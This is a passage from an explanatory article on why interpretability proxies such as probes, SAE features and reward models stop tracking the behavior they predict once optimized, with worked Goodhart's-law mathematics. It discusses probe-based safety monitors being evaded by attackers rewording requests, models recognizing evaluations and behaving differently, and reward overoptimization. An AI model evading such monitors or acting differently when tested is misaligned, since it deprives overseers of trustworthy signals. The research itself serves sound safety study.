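# Why interpretability proxies stop tracking the behavior they were chosen to predict

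## Internal quantities used as stand-ins for behavior

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work produces numbers, such as how strongly a unit responds to a word or how confident a half-finished prediction is. Some of these numbers predict what the network will do, so researchers use them as proxies for the target behavior, which they would otherwise measure from the model's outputs. Proxies often work well while researchers only observe them, but when researchers deliberately increase a proxy, the target behavior often improves for a while, then stalls or gets worse.

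In one steering method, raising an internal confidence score improved a model's accuracy only up to a point. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a score that measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with the output weights of its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The score tends to be higher when the model's answer is right. Each time the model generated a token, they nudged its internal state in the direction that raises the score, and they varied the size of the nudge. The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 34.19% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, with no nudge and 36.24% with a nudge of size 0.3. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 50.94% to 54.05% at size 0.2. By size 0.5, accuracy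 had begun to fall again.

The gains were modest and uneven. The method produced 27 more right answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K. Across four test sets, it added 2.6 points overall but 14.4 points on the 5% of examples where the model had been least confident. When the model was confidently wrong, the same push could reinforce the error. Liu and colleagues think the decline at high strength probably happens because a large push distorts the model's internal representation, but they did not test this separately.

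### What there is to measure

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers from one layer to the next, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream, which *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the state that each attention and feed-forward block adds to. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, whereas its weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

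Attention blocks move information between tokens. For each token, they compute a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much information to take from each token in view. The attention mass on a chosen set of tokens, such as the instructions at the top of a prompt, is the total weight on those tokens. Feed-forward blocks consist of neurons, each with a single activation.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so measuring them individually can mislead, and so can reading attention patterns, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) summarizes a common hypothesis called superposition, which holds that networks have more concepts than neurons and store the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Much of the field therefore looks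 for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations, and has three main ways of finding them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. Training a probe takes labeled examples, but tens to hundreds are sometimes enough, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

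A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to rebuild the activations x from a longer list of numbers z, most of which must be zero. In the version that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₀ counts the active entries and λ sets the penalty for each one. Every entry of z has its own direction, called an SAE feature, which often matches a recognizable concept. The same paper treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Someone has to supply the labels afterwards, usually by looking at the text that activates each feature, and those labels can be wrong.

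A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to make a behavior more or less likely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the standard recipe, which takes the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that show the behavior and on prompts that do not. Steering replaces the residual stream h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Researchers can also steer with an SAE feature by holding its activation at a chosen value. A strength sweep is an experiment that measures behavior at many strengths.

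### Why anyone relies on a proxy

Researchers often use an internal quantity because grading the behavior itself costs too much. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model with web search to check whether a model had invented a fact, then trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The probes graded each correction at about one ninetieth of the cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking all of a deployed system's traffic with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running it. Their probes for cyberattack requests matched such a checker at less than one ten-thousandth of its cost, because they read activations that the monitored model already computes. *GateWatch* (2026), a monitoring system that also reuses the monitored model's activations, includes a stress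 test with 1,000 probes running at once.

Other behaviors are too rare to study from outputs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 outputs from each of six models and had another model judge whether the text showed any awareness of being tested. The judge found it in at most 6.1% of any model's outputs, and in only 0.17% of one model's, or about five outputs. A probe gives a score for every prompt, even when the output shows no such awareness. Some dangerous behaviors have had little opportunity to occur. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks where models are probably not yet in use.

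A model can also recognize an evaluation and act differently because of it, in which case good test results reveal little about its behavior in deployment. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it stated so often that it was being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model has learned about evaluations may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions them. In such cases, an internal measurement may be the most direct sign of the problem.

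Researchers want a proxy when the target behavior is rare, hidden or hard to measure, but this also leaves few observations to check the proxy against. Heidari and colleagues were able to check a probe that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. They found that the probe's score on a given prompt had almost no relation to whether the model went on to mention a test. The absolute rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did as well or better.

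### Four uses of a proxy

How far one can trust a proxy depends on how one uses it. Optimization pressure, or how hard someone pushes the proxy, tends to grow across four uses: reading, selecting, intervening and training.

Reading an internal quantity puts the least pressure on it. In the Gemini system, a probe score above some threshold triggers a safeguard, and the model itself doesn't change. Even without pressure, a probe can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Attackers can also apply pressure by repeatedly rewording a harmful request until the score drops, and the improvements Kramár and colleagues made did little to stop attackers who adapted in this way.

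Selection means generating several outputs and keeping those with the best scores. The most common form, best-of-n, keeps the top one of n samples, so a larger n puts more selection pressure on the score. The model is unchanged and the candidates are its ordinary outputs, but the score is now used to choose between them rather than just read. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe for correct answers had a good overall AUROC, yet picking the answer with the highest score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. The overall AUROC mostly reflected the difference between questions the model could answer and questions it could not. Selection only compares answers to the same question, and among those the AUROC was 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other.

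Intervening means changing the internal quantity directly, by adding a steering vector, fixing the value of an SAE feature or rescaling attention. Strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. An intervention may change behavior even when measuring the quantity does not predict that behavior. When Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations, the models mentioned being tested more often, although the probe's score had barely predicted such mentions.

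Unlike the other uses of a proxy, training on it changes the model's weights, and with them the activations that the proxy summarizes. Prasad and colleagues used their probes' scores as a reward, which made the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Their full system cut invented facts by 58% by combining three of the four uses: probes flagged doubtful claims, best-of-32 selection picked the corrections, and training had improved the model that wrote them. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the model inventing less before any correction. After training, researchers can keep measuring the model with the original probe, called a frozen probe, or train a new one on the changed model's activations, called a refitted probe, and the two can disagree.

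The order is only a rule of thumb, since choosing the best of ten thousand outputs may well put more optimization pressure on a proxy than making a small change to the activations.

### Decoupling

Decoupling is the point after which more optimization pressure keeps raising the proxy while the target behavior stalls or worsens. Before that point, both rise, each measured on its own scale. Optimization pressure here can mean the number of samples, the steering strength or the number of training steps.

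The behavior curve has to come from a held-out measure, one not used in the selection or training, because otherwise it may just duplicate the proxy. It also has to track one named behavior. In the simplified model used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, more steering makes the chosen concept steadily more likely in the output, but even slight steering makes prediction of ordinary text worse. Whether such an intervention has decoupled at a given strength therefore depends on which of the two behaviors someone cares about.

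A plateau and a reversal call for different responses. On a plateau, more pressure doesn't improve the behavior, and the main danger is that people mistake the rising proxy for progress. In a reversal, less pressure would have given a better result. Writers often fail to distinguish the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, puts the useful limit of best-of-n with an imperfect scorer at roughly 64 to 256 samples, beyond which accuracy "plateaus or decreases". *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues (2022) with measuring how this kind of selection over-optimizes a proxy reward as n grows. A reversal need not erase the whole gain. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, a broad range of steering strengths still beat no steering.

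Similar single-peaked curves appear elsewhere, such as when *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) varies the strength of SAE features, but they are not universal. For two of the five traits in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering only suppressed the model's usual behavior, so there was no useful range of steering strengths. Also, if a sweep stops early, the top of a peak can look like a plateau.

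### Goodhart's law and the four explanations

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that any regularity seen in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for high values of its error. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the person applying the pressure breaks the relationship by intervening, for example by setting the proxy directly without affecting the goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent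 with different goals breaks it, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The four main explanations of decoupling for proxies inside neural networks only partly match these variants. Selection on error is the regressional variant, in which the highest scores are partly due to luck. Correlation without causation is one form of the causal variant. The quantity predicted the behavior without producing it, so raising the quantity does nothing useful. Limited range is close to the extremal variant, because the quantity does produce the behavior, but only when it is near its usual values. Drift under training has no exact counterpart. Training changes what the measurement picks up, so the same score comes to mean something else. Ordinary training can cause this by reinforcing whatever raises the score, even in a model with no goals of its own, so the adversarial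 variant, which would make the model an opponent of the probe, is an imperfect match.

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that their variants often occur together, and so do these explanations. Suppose a team trains a model against a probe for honesty and the model's answers become less honest. The probe may have been noisy, it may have detected a confident tone instead of honesty, training may have pushed the activations outside the range of the probe's examples, and the meaning of the probe's score may have changed during training. Evidence for one of these explanations does not rule out the others. It still matters which one contributed most, because the remedies differ. More labeled examples can make a probe less noisy, but they will not turn a correlate of honesty into a cause of it.

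## The statistical explanation: selection magnifies measurement error

Selection on error is the simplest of the four explanations. It requires only a measure that is sometimes wrong and a procedure that keeps the outputs with the highest scores. An output can rank near the top because it is good or because its score is too high, and the stricter the selection, the more the scores of the selected outputs tend to overstate their quality. The same thing happens when people are selected by exam scores or hiring tests. If this accounts for decoupling, the explanation needs to assume nothing about neural networks except that their proxies are imperfect.

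### Noise alone shrinks the gains

Let M be the score a proxy gives an output, and let G be the goal, the output's true value on the target behavior. Suppose M = G + ε, where the error ε is independent of G and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now take all the outputs that score exactly m. G and ε have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so on average they contribute equally. Since they add up to m,

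E[G | M = m] = m/2.

When the goal G and the measurement error ε have equal variances, error makes up half of a high score on average. More generally, the goal's share of the score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)). Under best-of-n selection with equal variances, the expected goal value is 1.09 at n = 10, 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before, but the expected goal value keeps rising.

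Manheim and Garrabrant use this model for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They consider the effect unavoidable because any inexact measure drifts away from the goal among the highest scores. The goal keeps rising as the gap between it and the score grows, so the gap is not yet decoupling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also concluded that the goal should keep rising under their version of the model, X̂ = X + Z, where X is the goal and Z the noise. When the goal fell in their experiments, they inferred that the noise distribution had a different shape or that there was another cause.

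If score and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, the expected goal rises linearly with the score, even when the measurement error is not independent of the goal. Selecting for higher scores can therefore start to lower the expected goal only when the two are not jointly normal.

### A few flattering errors are enough

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs score 5 on a probe but have a goal value of 0. For the other 99%, the score equals the goal value, which follows a standard normal distribution. The table compares best-of-n under this probe with best-of-n under the noisy proxy above.

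| n | Noisy proxy: score | Noisy proxy: goal | Fooled probe: score | Fooled probe: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | about 0 |

The fooled probe is the better of the two at n = 10 but useless at n = 1,000, even though its score rises at every step. If the sample contains an output that fools the probe, that output almost always scores highest. The expected goal is therefore roughly the expected maximum of n normal draws times 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the sample contains no such output. As n grows, the maximum rises slowly while 0.99ⁿ shrinks exponentially, so their product peaks at about 1.53, near n = 22.

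This probe would look good in ordinary checks. Its score has a 0.89 correlation with the goal across all outputs, and a random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of including none that fool it. If only one output in a thousand fooled the probe, the peak would move to about n = 130.

A more general result comes from Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, who showed that best-of-n depends on a proxy only through its ranking of the outputs. If Q(u) is the average goal of outputs at quantile u of the score, the expected goal under best-of-n is

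V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Best-of-n performance can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-ranked outputs are worse than lower-ranked ones over some range of ranks.

This also limits what an AUROC can reveal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when the proxy's AUROC among answers to the same question is above 0.5. With many samples, only the extreme scores in each group matter. If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean (μc > μw)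 but incorrect answers have the wider spread (σw > σc). The two maxima draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²].

n* is the crossover, not the exact peak, and it is very sensitive to the difference in spread. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

### How the error's tail sets the limit

How much we can learn from an extreme score depends on the error's tail, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and an output scores 100. The error must then be between 99 and 100. If errors are normal with variance 1, an error of 99 is about 10⁴³ times as likely as one of 100, so the output is almost certainly good. If their density falls exponentially, as e⁻ˣ, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely, and this ratio stays the same however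 high the score goes. If the density falls as a power law, say x⁻⁴, the smaller error is only 4% more likely, so we learn almost nothing about whether the output is good.

Gui and colleagues proved the general version for a bounded goal and independent error, writing the proxy as S = R + ε, where R is the goal and ε is the error. With normal errors, the expected value of R climbs toward its maximum as selection strengthens. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential, it returns to the average for unselected outputs, so stronger selection eventually undoes any gain from moderate selection.

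El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found the plateau and the power-law reversal in worked cases where the proxy M is the goal G plus an error ξ. For power-law errors, they estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the chosen fraction drops below √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At ρ = 0.99, this threshold is 14% of candidates. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal is heavy-tailed too, the effect depends on which tail is thicker, and an error with a thinner tail than the goal's does little harm.

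Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = X + V, where V is the goal and X is the error (Gao and colleagues use X for the goal). They studied selection that keeps only outputs with U above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal falls back to its average without selection. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the expected value of the goal grows without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

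Light tails offer less protection when the error depends on the goal. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n can do worse than random choice if errors are normal but have their largest variance among bad outputs. In one of their simulations, this kind of error caused a reversal even though the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.83. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only outputs of middling quality have any error, and that error is normal with mean zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so the expected goal stays bounded. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it works out to 1, the upper edge of the middling range.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, but thicker tails for worse outputs. The expected goal then falls without bound.

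Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) name these outcomes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They consider outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. Their setup defines the error ξ by G = M + ξ, but their results use M = G + ξ, where a positive error inflates the score.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal above the threshold | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
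| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level lower than its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

Normally distributed error is benign when the goal is also normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that this holds even when the two are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their example of the strong outcome, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is near zero. The goal fell faster when the error's tail was lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when the error depends on the goal.

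El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" differently, for a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores. A bounded goal with independent power-law error is strong by their definition but weak by the later definition, because the goal returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum. The later "weak" category therefore includes both plateaus and reversals.

These definitions also describe limits that practical selection may never approach. In the fooled-probe example, every output scoring above 5 is good, so the example formally counts as "no Goodhart". With best-of-n sampling, the expected goal does recover to around 5 by n = 10 million, but someone sampling 1,000 outputs would still get nothing.

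### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known measurements of over-optimization are from 2022 and concern reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every level of selection, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then selected outputs by proxy score and measured the gold score.

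They expressed optimization pressure as a distance d = √KL, where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far selection shifts the distribution of outputs away from the model's usual one. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured as a gain over no selection, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

with α and β fitted separately for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and is back at zero at twice that distance. For large n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the peak falls near n = exp(1 + α²/4β²). A peak at d = 2 means about 150 samples, and one at d = 2.5 means about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a higher proxy score, followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d).

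They attributed part of the shortfall to ordinary noise, but expected the fall itself to come mainly from proxies scoring outputs unlike their training data. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. Since independent light-tailed errors can't cause a fall, they suspected that the errors depended on the goal, though they allowed that OpenAI's proxies may have had heavier tails. The two accounts are compatible, because a proxy that goes wrong mainly on unusual outputs has errors that depend on the output.

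*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and n up to 8,192, varying the number of labeled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √log M, so more labels raise the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. Based on their theory, they recommend letting KL grow like log M, which for best-of-n means increasing n no faster than in proportion to M.

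### How well the explanation predicts failures

If a proxy gives some bad outputs the very highest scores, choosing the top-scoring output will eventually select them, given enough samples. In practice, that may take more samples than anyone draws. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. Only one combination met their strict test for a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked with 2 answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others got worse from the first extra sample, which means the proxy was bad from the start.

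This is weak support for the view in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimization. Measured scores don't suggest that heavy tails are usual either. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tails of reward scores closely follow a normal curve across various prompts and models. However, the theorems are about errors, and this evidence is only about scores.

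Maier and colleagues have better support for their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A curve that is still rising may turn later. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, one family of heavy-tailed errors was bound to produce a reversal eventually, but its mildest member was still improving at n = 512. In the reward-model data, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where a limit on n would help, with an AUROC of 0.355. The actual quality of the top-scoring answers (0.983) and overall rank accuracy (0.972) predicted this much better, so better proxies do tend to be safer. Both of these measures need answers labeled right or wrong. Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that needs no labels, but it assumes that the scores form two normally distributed groups and that the group with the higher average is the correct one.

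The turning point can also move for reasons the statistical explanation doesn't cover. Gui and colleagues had one reward model score the same pool of math answers in different formats. When the model scored the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no clear decline afterwards. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The change in chat format may have caused the fall, rather than the missing question, because there was no clear decline when the question was masked but the usual layout was kept. The noise model can describe this failure afterwards, but predicting it would have required facts about the network.

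The same gap appears when researchers choose between internal quantities. Two probes can have the same AUROC even though only one scores a rare kind of output wrongly, and the noise model gives no way to tell which. The mathematics should apply to probes and SAE features used for best-of-n, since only the ranking matters, but the measurements above all come from reward models. The mathematics also assumes a fixed pool of ordinary outputs to choose from. Liu and colleagues steered a model toward higher internal confidence, and its accuracy eventually fell. These formulas do not cover that reversal, because steering changed how the model produced each answer rather than selecting among finished ones.

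## The correlation explanation: predicting behavior without causing it

A proxy can pick out good answers merely because it tends to accompany them, but steering the model by raising the proxy will improve its answers only if the proxy affects what the model does. According to the correlation explanation, many proxies never had such an effect. They predicted the behavior because both depended on something else in the network.

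### How a probe can read a by-product

Suppose a model computes whether a statement is true, and call that computation C. The result determines the model's answer, but it also leaves a trace, B, elsewhere in the activations, and no later layer uses B. A researcher trains a probe that happens to read B.

```
            ┌──> later layers ──> answer
input ──> C ┤
            └──> B ──> probe score
```

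As long as the researcher only observes the model, B can predict the answer as well as C, and the probe might have an AUROC of 1. If the researcher sets B to a higher value, the probe's score rises but the answer stays the same, because no arrow leads from B to the answer. Similarly, turning a speedometer's needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. In the notation of causal inference, P(answer | B = b) depends on b, but P(answer | do(B = b)) doesn't, where do(B = b) means setting B from outside instead of observing it.

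A probe's training does not favor C over B. If the activations contain a noisy copy of each, with independent noise, the most accurate linear probe combines the two, because two noisy readings predict better than one. Part of the probe's direction then represents a by-product, and steering along that part does not change the behavior.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced the problem to researchers training the probe after the model, without regard to the model's own task. A good probe score therefore indicates that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to read it from the activations.

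The intervention studies that Belinkov reviews give mixed results on how often this happens. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the direction it used. Removing a property that probes had read well did not always harm the model's word predictions much. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust the activations. This made the model better at sentences testing subject-verb agreement but made little difference on ordinary text. Some probes evidently do read what the model uses, but we can't tell which ones from their accuracy.

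### The gap between prediction and control

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, used the name "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best direction for predicting a behavior differs from the best one for steering it. Spurious correlations can cause this, but they suggested that attention could make it especially common. Suppose a layer adds to each token's activations a rotated copy of the previous token's:

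t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁.

If v is the direction for toxic content, toxicity shows up along v when the current word is toxic and along Av when the previous word was. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, could learn Av and predict well. But the model's next word might depend mostly on v, in which case subtracting Av would do little. The best correction would subtract a mixture c₁v + c₂Av, and finding the two weights would take experiments. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative.

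More direct evidence comes from Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), who analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would have given about two.

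Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score, but they also had some effect on the model's answers. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, deleting probe-only features flipped 8.5% of answers, compared with 12.2% for shared features and 1% for random ones.

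A formula from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, allows for such intermediate cases. They mark each token in the vocabulary with r = 1 if it expresses the concept and r = 0 if it doesn't. For a small push along a direction v, the change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv),

where J describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the activations. The standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely in the current context (or already almost certain). The third, alignment, is how far the push favors those tokens over others. A pure by-product has zero capacity, so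 the whole product is zero.

In four language models, most of the capacity lay in a few dozen directions, about 1% of those available. Linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, but standard steering vectors had 26% more than the probes. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had apparently relied on directions that were useless for control and that they could give up with little loss of detection accuracy. The confined probes often did no better than standard steering vectors, so much of the gain only brought probes up to the level of existing steering methods.

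The best probe and the best steering vector often differ, but not always by much. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions. In all six of its main comparisons, the best direction for steering was closer to the standard steering vector than the best direction for probing was. But in two of its three models, a probe for detecting questions the model couldn't answer steered almost as strongly as the standard steering vector.

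### Interpretable features and useful features

People often choose SAE features because they are easy to understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score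 was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one is low. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to calculate the score.

The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.298 therefore means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but there was no clear relationship among the densest.

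One likely reason is that the interpretability score here depends on which text activates a feature, while the steering score depends on what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) had already scored features separately on input and output. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior was not the best way to steer it.

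Wang and colleagues proposed using a small intervention to select features. They amplified each feature in turn, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and looked for good steering features among those with the largest changes in either direction. The table gives average steering scores, out of a maximum of 2.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
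|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe the new rule as 52.52% better than the output score, but this figure is the percentage-point difference between two average improvements over no selection, 127.6% for the new rule and 75.1% for the output score. Compared directly with the output score, the new rule scored 41%, 37% and 13% higher on the three models. Some of that advantage may be selection on error, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. All the scores are far below the maximum.

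Among the features chosen by the new rule, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE steers better. But they do suggest that the effect of a small intervention predicts steering better than a good description does.

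### Rewarding a robot for its internal features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an attempt to improve a simulated robot's behavior by increasing a proxy inside Octo-Base, the network that controls it. Octo-Base's SAE features seemed to track the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers turned these features into a reward and chose the candidate action sequence with the highest reward. The chosen sequences had much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones.

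The robot completed its task on one of four seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random elements of an episode). Choosing sequences at random also succeeded on one of four, as did choosing them by the reward from random features. The unmodified policy succeeded on all four, and the researchers' manual sampler succeeded on three.

Four episodes are too few to establish much. With one success in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to 81%. If the SAE reward and the manual sampler were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes to one would occur about half the time. The unmodified policy also always completed these episodes, so the test could not have shown an improvement over it.

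Even a larger experiment with the same outcome would not clearly support the correlation explanation. A feature doesn't have to cause anything to be useful for choosing among candidate actions, so a by-product that was reliably higher for better actions would have helped. The features may instead have reflected differences between episodes. If some episodes are easier, both the features and the success rate could be higher in them, even though the features don't indicate which action to take next. The probe that mostly separated easy questions from hard ones had the same weakness. The association in the pilot could also have been due to chance.

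### Editing facts where a model stores them

An older dispute is about where to change a network. Causal tracing is meant to locate a fact within the network. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the building's name reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Researchers used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit in ROME, a method that replaces a fact by rewriting weights in one layer.

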